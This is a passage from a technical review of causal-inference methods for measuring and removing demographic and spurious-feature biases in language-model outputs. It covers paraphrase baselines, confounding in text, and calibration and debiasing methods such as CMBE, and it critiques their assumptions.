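VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss an operation that several surgeons perform. "The effect of surgery" on a patient has a single value only if the patient would fare equally well with every surgeon. They call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. In a text, the wordings take the place of the surgeons. If $X_i(z, k)$ is input $i$ with the feature set to $z$ by means of wording $k$, the condition is:

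$$f(X_i(z, k)) = f(X_i(z, k')) \quad \text{for all wordings } k \text{ and } k' \text{ of } z$$

The measured effect of a user's race can depend on how the prompt signals it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports results from 14.8 million prompts asking Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signal race through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement, or African American Vernacular English. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right either, because the cues may have different effects,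 in which case there is no single true effect of race.

The researchers also measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each prompt, compared with the answer without a cue. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts were almost identical for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98). When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only 0.66. The shifts therefore depended mostly on the form of the cue. This was clearest in OLMo-2, which never guessed "Black" from the dialect when asked for the user's race, yet had larger dialect gaps in its advice than any other model. A model's stated guess is weak evidence about its internal processing, but this result suggests that a dialect can change answers without the model identifying anybody's race.

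In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a writing style associated with women or men affected language-model responses more than a man's or woman's name in the sign-off did. A developer who removed names from prompts would leave the stronger gender cue in place.

VanderWeele and Hernan point out that an average over versions can still be useful. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know the average result over the surgeons who might operate. For texts, the equivalent is:

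$$\mathbb{E}[f(X(1, K_1))] - \mathbb{E}[f(X(0, K_0))]$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_0$ are the wordings that actually occur with and without the feature. Suppose a name raises the chance of a favorable answer by 4 percentage points and a dialect lowers it by 2. If 75% of users reveal their race by name and 25% by dialect, the average effect is +2.5 points. If the percentages are reversed, it is −0.5 points. The sign depends on who uses the model and how they write, so an auditor needs to report the mix of cues along with the result.

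In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl responds to critics who had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because it depends on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise. He says the effect refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention, one that changes obesity and nothing more than necessary. This gives the question a meaning, but it doesn't help an experimenter who has to choose actual words, since even replacing "he" with "she", which is about as small as an edit can be, changes more than gender.

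According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a stable effect also requires that one individual's outcome not depend on how others are treated. Separate prompts to a model with fixed weights meet this requirement, but a prompt that asks the model to rank four applicants does not, because changing one applicant's name can move the other three up or down.

### Comparing texts that people wrote

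An experimenter who compares existing texts with and without a feature has to assume that no unmeasured confounder makes the two groups different. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) examine whether polite complaints about financial companies are more likely to get a response within 15 days. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one, but after adjustment for the rest of the text, politeness raised the probability by 20 points. One possible reason for the difference is that people write more politely about problems that take longer to solve.

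Confounding can occur even in an experiment that assigns names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether rewording the instructions changed how five models rated applicants from 1 to 5. In a subset of their data, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, versus 3.39 for the comparison group. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

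If the reader is a language model, nothing outside the prompt can be a confounder, because the prompt is the model's only input. Adjusting for the entire text would therefore account for every confounder, but it leaves no overlap, because no impolite complaint has exactly the same words as a polite one. Given the whole text, the probability that a complaint is polite is either 0 or 1, and an estimator that divides by this probability fails.

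Gui and Veitch's solution is to keep only the information that helps predict the outcome. Let $Z$ be 1 for a polite complaint and 0 for an impolite one, and let $Y$ be 1 if a timely response arrives. They train DistilBERT, a small language model, to make two predictions for every complaint $X$:

$$Q_1(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1, X], \qquad Q_0(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0, X]$$

These are the chances of a timely response if the complaint were polite and if it were impolite. Complaints with the same two numbers are comparable, however different their wording. Words such as "please" that only indicate politeness drop out, so the two numbers usually no longer reveal whether the complaint was polite. A second model estimates the probability $e_i$ that a complaint with these two numbers is polite. The estimate for the $n_1$ polite complaints is then:

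$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\left[\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1}\big(Y_i - Q_0(X_i)\big) - \sum_{i:\,Z_i=0}\frac{e_i}{1-e_i}\big(Y_i - Q_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

The first sum compares the actual outcomes of the polite complaints with the outcomes DistilBERT predicts for them without the politeness. The second corrects for DistilBERT's errors, which can only be checked on impolite complaints, and gives more weight to the impolite complaints that most resemble polite ones. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so both can be moderately inaccurate without ruining the result.

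In simulations with a known effect, this estimator had a smaller error than DistilBERT's predictions alone in seven of eight settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, compared with 0% to 2% without the correction. The method also needs DistilBERT to predict well for combinations it has rarely seen, such as an impolite version of a very polite letter. If nearly all complaints of some kind are polite, no choice of summary can supply the missing comparisons. An experimenter can detect this problem by checking whether $e_i$ is close to 1 for many of those complaints, provided the two predictions are accurate.

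### Isolated effects

Any summary of a text leaves something out. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study how much error this can cause. They start from two different effects. Funny film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so readers' reaction to them combines the effects of humor and optimism. Lin and colleagues call this combination the natural effect of humor. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the humor while giving the rest of the text, $W$, the same distribution $P^*$ in both groups:

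$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim P^*}\big[Y(1, W) - Y(0, W)\big]$$

This is an average treatment effect if $P^*$ is the distribution of $W$ in all texts, and an effect on the treated if $P^*$ is the distribution of $W$ in texts that have the feature. In the invented inference data from earlier, the naive difference of 0.445 was the natural effect of word overlap, and 0.145 was its isolated effect. A debiasing method meant to preserve task signal needs the isolated effect.

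To estimate it, Lin and colleagues replace $W$ with a summary, such as counts of words in certain categories or an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. They then measure two properties of the summary. Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the mean squared error when predicting the outcome from the feature and the summary. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the mean square of the weights that make the two groups comparable. Lower values are better for both. If $\hat{\tau}$ is the effect that the summary implies, its squared error has an upper limit:

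$$(\hat{\tau} - \tau^*)^2 \le \sigma^2\, \nu^2\, C_Y^2\, C_D^2$$

$C_Y$ and $C_D$ measure how much the omitted information would help to predict the outcome and the presence of the feature. Nobody can calculate them from the data, because they describe what is missing. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how large the product of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ can be before the estimate might have the wrong sign. This threshold is the robustness value, $|\hat{\tau}| / (\sigma\nu)$.

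A more detailed summary usually improves fidelity and worsens overlap. If every text has a 50% chance of having the feature given its summary, the weights are 2 and −2, and $\nu^2$ is 4. If a more detailed summary lowers this chance to 1% for every text, $\nu^2$ rises to about 101. The error can then be five times as large for the same $C_Y$ and $C_D$, though improved fidelity may offset this.

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews with a simulated outcome that depended on ten categories of words. As they expanded the summary from two categories to nine, the estimates approached the true effect, as expected when the summary eventually contains everything that matters.

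A harder test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs. A clinical trial had measured the true difference between the drugs. Many summaries of the posts were tried, and every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. The embedding from a model called MPNet had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval. Some estimates of $\nu^2$ were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares and shows how noisy these diagnostics can be. The experiment therefore supports the warning about overlap better than it supports any particular estimate.

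With a language model, an experimenter can usually avoid these difficulties by editing the text and running the model again. The rest of the text stays nearly the same, but the experimenter still has to determine how much of the change in output comes from the feature and how much from the act of editing.

### The paraphrase baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much a model's answers change after an edit that should not matter. They took 919 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset in which the patient's gender was irrelevant, and swapped all the gendered words. Separately, they had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

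| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Judging by the paraphrases, the 8B model seems to be sensitive to wording in general. Without them, 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The 70B model was steadier overall, but gender changed its answers more often than paraphrasing did, by 1.4 points. This difference is small and would not be significant after correcting for the four tests that Yang and colleagues ran on these questions. But it is larger than the 8B model's difference of 0.8 points, so the 8B result shouldn't be assumed to hold for the 70B model.

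A fair baseline paraphrase has to change as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens paraphrased in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore count the tokens that the edit of interest inserts, deletes or replaces, and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all fail, they normally use the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the target. For a gender swap that replaced one token of a 58-token message about arm pain, the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

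The matching worked well for small edits but not for large ones. For edits of more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough to the size of the edit, and the rest changed too little. A baseline that is too small makes an edit look more influential than it is, so the poor matching cannot explain why an edit failed to exceed the baseline.

### Five ways to measure a change

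The simplest measure of an edit's effect is the share of answers that change. Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how closely a model's "yes" and "no" answers before an edit agree with those after it. All three use only the final answers, so they don't detect a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

The other two measures compare the probabilities. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for answer $k$ before the edit and $q_k$ its probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the drop in the logarithm of the probability, weighting each answer by its original probability:

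$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k\,(\log p_k - \log q_k)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of probabilities with their average, $m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{\text{KL}(p, m) + \text{KL}(q, m)}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02.

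Each prompt has one divergence for the edit of interest and one for its paraphrase. Yang and colleagues subtract the second from the first and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. For the three measures based on final answers, they resample the cases with replacement 1,000 times and count how often the edit has no more effect than the paraphrase.

A simulation imitated edits and paraphrases by adding random noise to real model outputs. JSD and KL often detected moderate effects that the other measures missed. The gap was widest where Llama-3.1-8B had answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, because there were few changes of answer to count. When the simulated edit had no effect, the tests falsely detected one 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

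Two checks with real prompts were similarly reassuring. Swapping the patient's gender changed far more answers to "Is this patient male?" than paraphrasing did. Making the patient a year older did not change far more answers than paraphrasing, although the KL result was narrowly significant at the 5% level for the 8B model.

### Which effects exceeded the baseline

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. MedPerturb has 100 patient cases and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should see a doctor, and needs resources such as a lab test. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add expressions of uncertainty, or add colorful language. Combining the questions and edits with two Llama-3.1 models from 2024 and five measures gives 120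 tests.

Only five results were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colorful language and the 8B model, on the questions about managing at home and seeing a doctor. Because the five measures use the same outputs, it is more informative to count combinations of edit, question and model, and 2 of 24 showed an effect. Gender had no significant effect on any question in either model. The colorful edits were also among those whose paraphrases were often too small, which may account for part of the effect.

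A model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded this sampling noise, including gender swaps for two questions in the 70B model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, so repeating the same prompt is not a sufficient control. However, the two tests also use different statistics, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

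One test used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, to compare a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles that differed in race, gender or age. None of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model. Yet describing the person as Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00.

They did find a clear effect in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. The gender swap went in both directions, so the analysis could use the direction of the change as well as its size:

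$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. The indicator $d_i$ is 1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The estimated $\beta$ was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model. Making a biography female moved the answer about half a unit of log-odds towards "nurse", and making it male moved it equally far towards "professor". This shift is bias because changing the pronouns does not change the person's profession.

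The effect of the gender swap barely shows in the share of changed answers, which was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than for the paraphrase. For most biographies, the models assigned a very high probability to one answer, and their log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centered on zero, a shift of 0.5 would change only about 1% of the answers. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's increase in changed answers over the paraphrase was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), although the regression still found a shift of −0.55 with near certainty.

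The regression only partly solves the problem of compound treatments. To explain the result, a wording effect unrelated to gender would have to reverse when the swap is reversed. A general reaction to edited text would not do this, but a reaction to how common "he" and "she" are could. Whether the effect comes from gender or word frequency hardly matters for the people described, because nearly every biography of a woman contains "she".

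### How much a null result proves

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may alter the meaning, which would make the baseline too high and the test too strict. In one of their examples, the patient with arm pain originally asks, "Should I be worried?!" In the paraphrase written as a baseline for the colorful version, the patient asks whether to be worried "or consider this urgent". A model that then recommends seeing a doctor is responding to task signal. Even changing "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" alters the description of a symptom, whereas the gender swap alters something that should be medically irrelevant. A model can therefore react more to gender than it should, but even more to the paraphrase.

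A more serious limitation is that JSD and KL measure the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose any small edit moves the log-odds at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and making a person female also lowers them by 0.5 every time. Comparing the average shifts after gender swaps and paraphrases would require about 50 texts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Comparing the squared changes, which is roughly what JSD does when changes are small, would require about 500. MedPerturb has 100 cases and DiscrimEval has 70. Yang and colleagues' simulations do not show this weakness because the simulated effects were as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them.

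This matters most for DiscrimEval. In the 70B model, all four changes of race raised the log-odds of "yes", by 0.69 to 1.00, and describing the person as 80 or older lowered them by 0.54 to 0.72. Yang and colleagues applied only the tests that ignore direction here, and these showed that the edits did not change the answers more than paraphrases did. It remains unknown whether the paraphrases also moved the answers in a consistent direction, so one cannot dismiss an average shift of 1.00 as noise.

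Paraphrasing can shift a model's predictions in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues also repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and compared eight groups of patients in pairs. Five of the 28 differences between groups were significant after correction, but so were 18 of the 28 paraphrase effects. GPT-5.2's paraphrases had shifted the average probability of refusing treatment, perhaps because it tends to write in a particular style. A better baseline would use several paraphrases of each text by different writers and compare their average signed shift with that of the demographic edit.

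The appendix of *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) documents a further problem with the DiscrimEval texts. A scenario about military recruits calls a 60-year-old white man "old", a white non-binary person of the same age "young", and a Black man "elderly". Age descriptions differ in this way in 59 of the 70 scenarios, and typos also vary with race and gender. Both the raw effects and the failure to exceed the baseline therefore come from comparisons that change more than the attribute being tested.

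Some demographic effects persist under a strict control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo word "standing" in the same position in otherwise identical prompts. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black" but fell by 0.008 with "standing". Inserting an extra word therefore cannot explain the increases. But the paper used only one placebo word, and other neutral adjectives might have had larger effects.

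A null result is more informative if the researchers show how large an effect they could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding artificial disparities to rankings of patients. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero. For hiring, they collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that an earlier study had found in charitable aid. For lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so their null results there do not rule out a penalty of 0.067. Yang and colleagues report no comparable limits for MedPerturb or DiscrimEval.

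Comparing the effect with that of paraphrases still helps in choosing a remedy. If a model changes one diagnosis in seven after any small rewording, it is unreliable for every patient, and making it ignore gender would fix little. A small shift that always goes the same way needs a different remedy, because it keeps disadvantaging the same people. A log-odds shift of −0.5 is negligible for a biography with log-odds of 15, but it lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, so it harms the people whose cases are close.

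## Subtracting an estimated effect from the prediction

If a feature shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction, one remedy is to estimate that effect and subtract it from each prediction. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) did this for natural language inference with CMBE (causal effect estimation-guided multi-bias elimination). CMBE changes only the output probabilities, so it needs no retraining, unlike the information-gain-guided method of Sun, Ding and colleagues, which rewrites the training data.

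### Bias polarity

CMBE requires a list of bias features and the label that each one favors, which Sun, Kan and colleagues call the feature's bias polarity. To find a feature's polarity, they sample items that have the feature, with each correct label equally common, and count how often the model gives each answer. They assume that a model unaffected by the feature would give each answer a third of the time.

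They first did this with ChatGPT-4o-latest. A later version of the paper, *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, repeats it with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Word overlap counts as high above 0.8 and low below 0.2. Similarity of meaning counts as high above 0.88 and low below 0.83 on BERTScore, which compares two sentences using a language model's representations of their words. In the last two rows, the premise mentions an occupation but no gender, and the hypothesis has a male subject.

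| Feature | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis more than five words shorter | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| Speculative word such as "might" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| High word overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Low word overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| High similarity of meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| Low similarity of meaning | 24.7% | 44.0% | 31.3% |
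| Mostly male occupation | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Mostly female occupation | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The lean towards "entailment" has weakened since ChatGPT-4o-latest, at least for short hypotheses, where the share of "entailment" answers fell from 43.7% to 39.4%. The occupation rows are much further from one third than the others. GPT-5.1 apparently infers the person's gender from the occupation, then treats a man in the hypothesis as the same person if the occupation is mostly male and as a different person if it is mostly female.

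### From average outputs to a correction

To get from a polarity to a correction, CMBE uses the model's probabilities instead of counting answers. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each label a probability of one third, and let $\bar{p}_b$ be the model's average output over label-balanced items with feature $b$. The estimated effect of the feature is the difference:

$$\hat{e}_b = \bar{p}_b - u$$

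Sun and colleagues used 15 items for each feature. An input often has several features whose effects may not simply add up, so they also fitted a weight $w_b$ for each feature in a combination, using 90 further items. The weighted sum should match the model's average departure from uniform on items with the whole combination. CMBE then subtracts this sum from the prediction for an input $x$ with the features $B(x)$:

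$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) - \sum_{b \in B(x)} w_b\, \hat{e}_b(y)$$

The table works through an invented example with two features, high word overlap and a short hypothesis, and weights of 0.8 and 0.6.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output with high overlap | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Estimated effect of high overlap | +0.17 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
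| Average output with a short hypothesis | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Estimated effect of a short hypothesis | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Weighted sum of the effects | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Original prediction | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Corrected prediction | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral". This happens whenever the model originally preferred "entailment" to "neutral" by less than 0.25, so the answer would stay "entailment" if the original probabilities were 0.70 and 0.25. The corrected numbers always sum to one because each effect sums to zero across the labels, but they can be negative. An entailment probability of 0.10, for example, would become −0.09, which is not a valid probability but doesn't prevent us from picking the label with the largest number.

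### Calibration methods

Several other methods adjust a model's output to correct its general preference for certain labels, not its reaction to a feature. This preference can be extreme. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) asked five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to sort sentences into two classes. When they named the classes "circle" and "square" and put eight labeled examples in the prompt, all five models answered "circle" for practically every sentence. A model that always answers "circle" gets half of a balanced test right, so you can't tell from its accuracy alone that it is ignoring the sentences.

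Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, replaces the input with a placeholder such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows can't come from the content, so the method divides the probabilities for each real input by those for the placeholder.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that a placeholder misses preferences triggered by a task's vocabulary. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when it read random English words. For random words from a collection of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Their domain-context calibration therefore builds $M = 20$ nonsense texts $r_j$ of average length from words in the texts to be classified, and divides by the model's average output on them:

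$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid r_j)}$$

On three collections of tweets, this raised GPT-3's average F1 score from 47.4 to 61.8.

Both methods can fail on tasks with two sentences. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the question and the answer are both "N/A", the model tends to predict that one entails the other because they are identical. Word overlap is a bias feature, and it is at its maximum in this placeholder prompt, so the calibration treats its effect as a general preference. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%.

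Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, uses the real inputs. It averages the model's score $s_y$ for each label over a batch of $M$ unlabeled inputs and subtracts the average:

$$s'_y(x) = s_y(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_y(x_j)$$

This raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on MNLI from 68.5% to 75.1%, while both older methods lowered it. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. In a variant, Zhou and colleagues multiply the average by a strength chosen using labeled examples, much as CMBE weights its effects. The variant raised mean accuracy over 13 tasks by only one point, from 74.3% to 75.3%.

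Batch calibration works best when the correct labels are about equally common. Suppose 80% of the items in a batch are entailments, and an accurate model's average probabilities are 0.80 for entailment, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. If the model gives one item probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, dividing by the averages gives 0.75, 2.33 and 1.00. The answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral", although the model had no bias to correct.

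*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by averaging the log-probabilities over about 100 labeled items with equal shares of each answer. It is the method most similar to CMBE, which also averages over label-balanced items but uses only items with a particular feature.

### Causal-guided active learning

*Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses an earlier step, finding the bias features. Its method, CAL, looks for pairs of items with different correct answers but similar representations inside the model. Du, Sun and colleagues argue that if the model had captured the meaning, items with similar representations would have the same correct answer, so whatever the two items share is probably a bias feature.

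Some pairs will look similar only because the model fails to capture their meaning. CAL excludes these by keeping only pairs where the model answers at least one item correctly. It gives priority to pairs where the model gave both items the same answer and assigned a low probability to the correct answer for the item it got wrong. It then keeps the parts of the two representations that nearly match, groups the pairs into clusters, and uses GPT-4 to describe what each cluster has in common. On MNLI, one description was "speculative language in the hypothesis", a feature that Sun and colleagues later studied with CMBE.

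CAL then adds a sentence to the prompt stating that the feature is unrelated to the task. With Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy from 65.9% to 67.4% on MNLI and from 52.9% to 55.5% on HANS, the test set of misleading high-overlap pairs. A manually written warning about word overlap did almost as well, with 67.2% and 55.0%. CAL needs access to a model's internal representations, but its feature descriptions can be reused with other models. Descriptions from Llama-2 raised GPT-4's accuracy on HANS from 65.1% to 67.8%.

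In CAL, "causal" describes the reasoning used to choose pairs. The method never estimates how much a feature changes the output, and a pair can meet CAL's criteria without any bias feature. For example, a model that confuses "The actor paid the doctor" with "The doctor paid the actor" may have failed to account for word order.

The methods therefore estimate quite different things:

| Method | Texts used | What the result measures |
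|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | A placeholder | Preference for a label without content |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | Preference given the task's vocabulary |
| Batch calibration | The unlabeled inputs themselves | Average output on the batch |
| RBCorr | About 100 label-balanced items | Average output on typical items |
| CMBE | 15 label-balanced items per feature, 90 for the weights | Departure from uniform on items with the features |
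| CAL | Pairs with similar representations and different answers | No amount, only a description of a feature |

### The five-bias benchmark

To test CMBE, Sun and colleagues created 12,000 items, each with five features that favor "entailment": a short hypothesis, high word overlap, high similarity of meaning, a speculative word, and a man in a mostly male occupation. Existing datasets contain few such items, and most of those really are entailments, so the researchers wrote templates and filled them with names, occupations, speculative words and pairs of verb phrases.

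In one entailment item, the premise is that Morgan is a plumber and he builds furniture from recycled wood to decorate the home and save costs. The hypothesis is that he might build furniture for these purposes. In contradiction items, the verb phrases conflict. For neutral items, the researchers reuse the verb phrases of an entailment item but remove "he" from the premise. They reason that the plumber could be a woman, so a hypothesis about "he" no longer follows.

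The table gives accuracy when the prompt contains no solved examples. Guessing would get 33.3%.

| Model | Uncorrected | Batch calibration | CMBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

CMBE is the most accurate method for both models, but batch calibration achieves 70% of CMBE's improvement for Llama and almost 90% for GPT-4o without using any information about the features. CMBE barely changed accuracy on MNLI, which shows that the correction does little harm on ordinary items. It also has less to correct there, because items in existing datasets rarely have more than two of the features, according to Sun and colleagues.

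### Does CMBE estimate a causal effect?

The objections below are the present author's own analysis, not findings of Sun and colleagues.

CMBE compares the model's predictions on items that have a feature with a uniform ideal. It never runs the model on counterfactual versions of those items that lack the feature, so its estimate also includes any general preference the model has for a label. If a model ignored its input and always returned (0.50, 0.28, 0.22), no feature would affect it, but CMBE would estimate that every feature raises the probability of "entailment" by 0.17.

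Bhatt and Ivanova found such preferences when they tested 12 models on SNLI and MNLI items with equal numbers of each label. The models generally had a strong preference for the answer "1", which stood for entailment, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B never answered "2", the code for contradiction. The models may have preferred the digit rather than entailment itself, but an estimate that uses the uniform distribution as its reference would attribute either preference to the features of the text.

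For GPT-5.1, the estimated effect of occupation depends heavily on the reference. Compared with the uniform distribution, a mostly male occupation seems to raise "entailment" by 25.6 percentage points, lower "neutral" by 27.0 and raise "contradiction" by 1.5. But "neutral" is just as rare for mostly female occupations. Compared with those, a mostly male occupation raises "entailment" by 22.9 points, lowers "contradiction" by 22.9 and leaves "neutral" unchanged. Something else must make "neutral" rare, perhaps that GPT-5.1 always assumes a gender.

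Removing a general preference can be useful, and batch calibration is designed to do it, but CMBE does it inconsistently. CMBE makes no correction to an item that has none of the listed features, although the model's general preference affects that item too. In the worked example, it subtracts the preference once for each feature, scaled by the weights, which adds up to 1.4 times the preference.

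In the causal graph behind the method, meaning and bias features have a common cause, and neither is a mediator for the other. Sun and colleagues want to remove the effect of the bias features, which they mislabel as an indirect effect.

By contrast, *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) debiases models that read both text and images, and its causal graph has a real mediator, since the input influences the answer both directly and through a misleading context. The method estimates the misleading part from the same item with its content removed, so each item has its own reference point. But an item without content is an unusual input and may mislead a model just as "N/A" does.

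Balancing the labels does not remove all confounding by meaning either, because two sets of items can have the same number of entailments while those in one set are harder to recognize.

### Adding up the effects

CMBE assumes that a weighted sum can represent the joint effect of several features. The later version of the paper roughly checks this on SNLI items that have high similarity of meaning, which favors "entailment", low word overlap, which favors "neutral", or both. Gemma-3-27B got 73.6% right when only the first feature was present, 71.5% when only the second was, and 74.3% when both were. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two biases partly cancel. But the three sets contain different sentences, and the gap between 73.6% and 74.3% is within sampling error for 6,000 items per set.

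Biases may not be separable. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of stereotype often made another worse. These methods differ from CMBE, but the result is a reason to measure the joint effect of biases directly instead of assuming it can be calculated from their separate effects.

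The weights have little meaning. The effects on the three labels sum to zero, so the fit has only two independent equations, but some combinations of features have up to four weights. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit equally well. If the fit is exact, the weighted sum equals the average departure from uniform on items with the whole combination, and the correction does not depend on the separate effects of the features.

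Even two weights can be very unstable, because features with the same polarity have similar effects. In the worked example, the weights of 0.8 and 0.6 imply that items with both features average about (0.52, 0.27, 0.20). If 90 other items averaged one percentage point lower for "neutral" and one higher for "contradiction", the weights would become −1.6 and 4.8. The correction for items with both features would hardly change, but nobody could interpret the weights as each feature's strength or safely reuse them for another combination of features.

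Fifteen items is also a very small sample. If the probability of "entailment" has a standard deviation of 0.3 among items with the same label, its average over 15 items has a standard error of about 0.08, which is almost as large as the estimated effect of a short hypothesis in the example (0.10).

The benchmark cannot reveal most of these problems because every item has the same five features and the labels are balanced. One correction therefore works for the whole test, and a batch average already includes the features' joint effect. This is probably why batch calibration comes so close to CMBE. A method that distinguishes between features would have a real advantage only on a mix of items that need different corrections.

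### The pronoun in the neutral items

A third of the benchmark depends on a debatable reading. If readers are told that Alex is a constable who did something, and are then asked whether "he" might have done it, many would take "he" to mean Alex and answer "entailment". Sun and colleagues label such items neutral because constables can be women. The case for "neutral" is weaker for some of the names, since their list of unisex names includes Liam, which is usually a man's name.

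A model that accepted the pronoun in every neutral item and made no other mistakes would score 66.7%. Any correction that changes answers from "entailment" to "neutral" will raise accuracy on these items, whether or not it identifies the effect of a bias feature.

Some entailment items are doubtful too. One of the six speculative words is "must", and if it expresses an obligation, the fact that a plumber builds furniture doesn't entail that he must build it.

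The later version of the paper contains indirect evidence that the labels affect the scores. It has 6,000 items with all five features and another 6,000 with three each, and tests models with and without reasoning before the answer.

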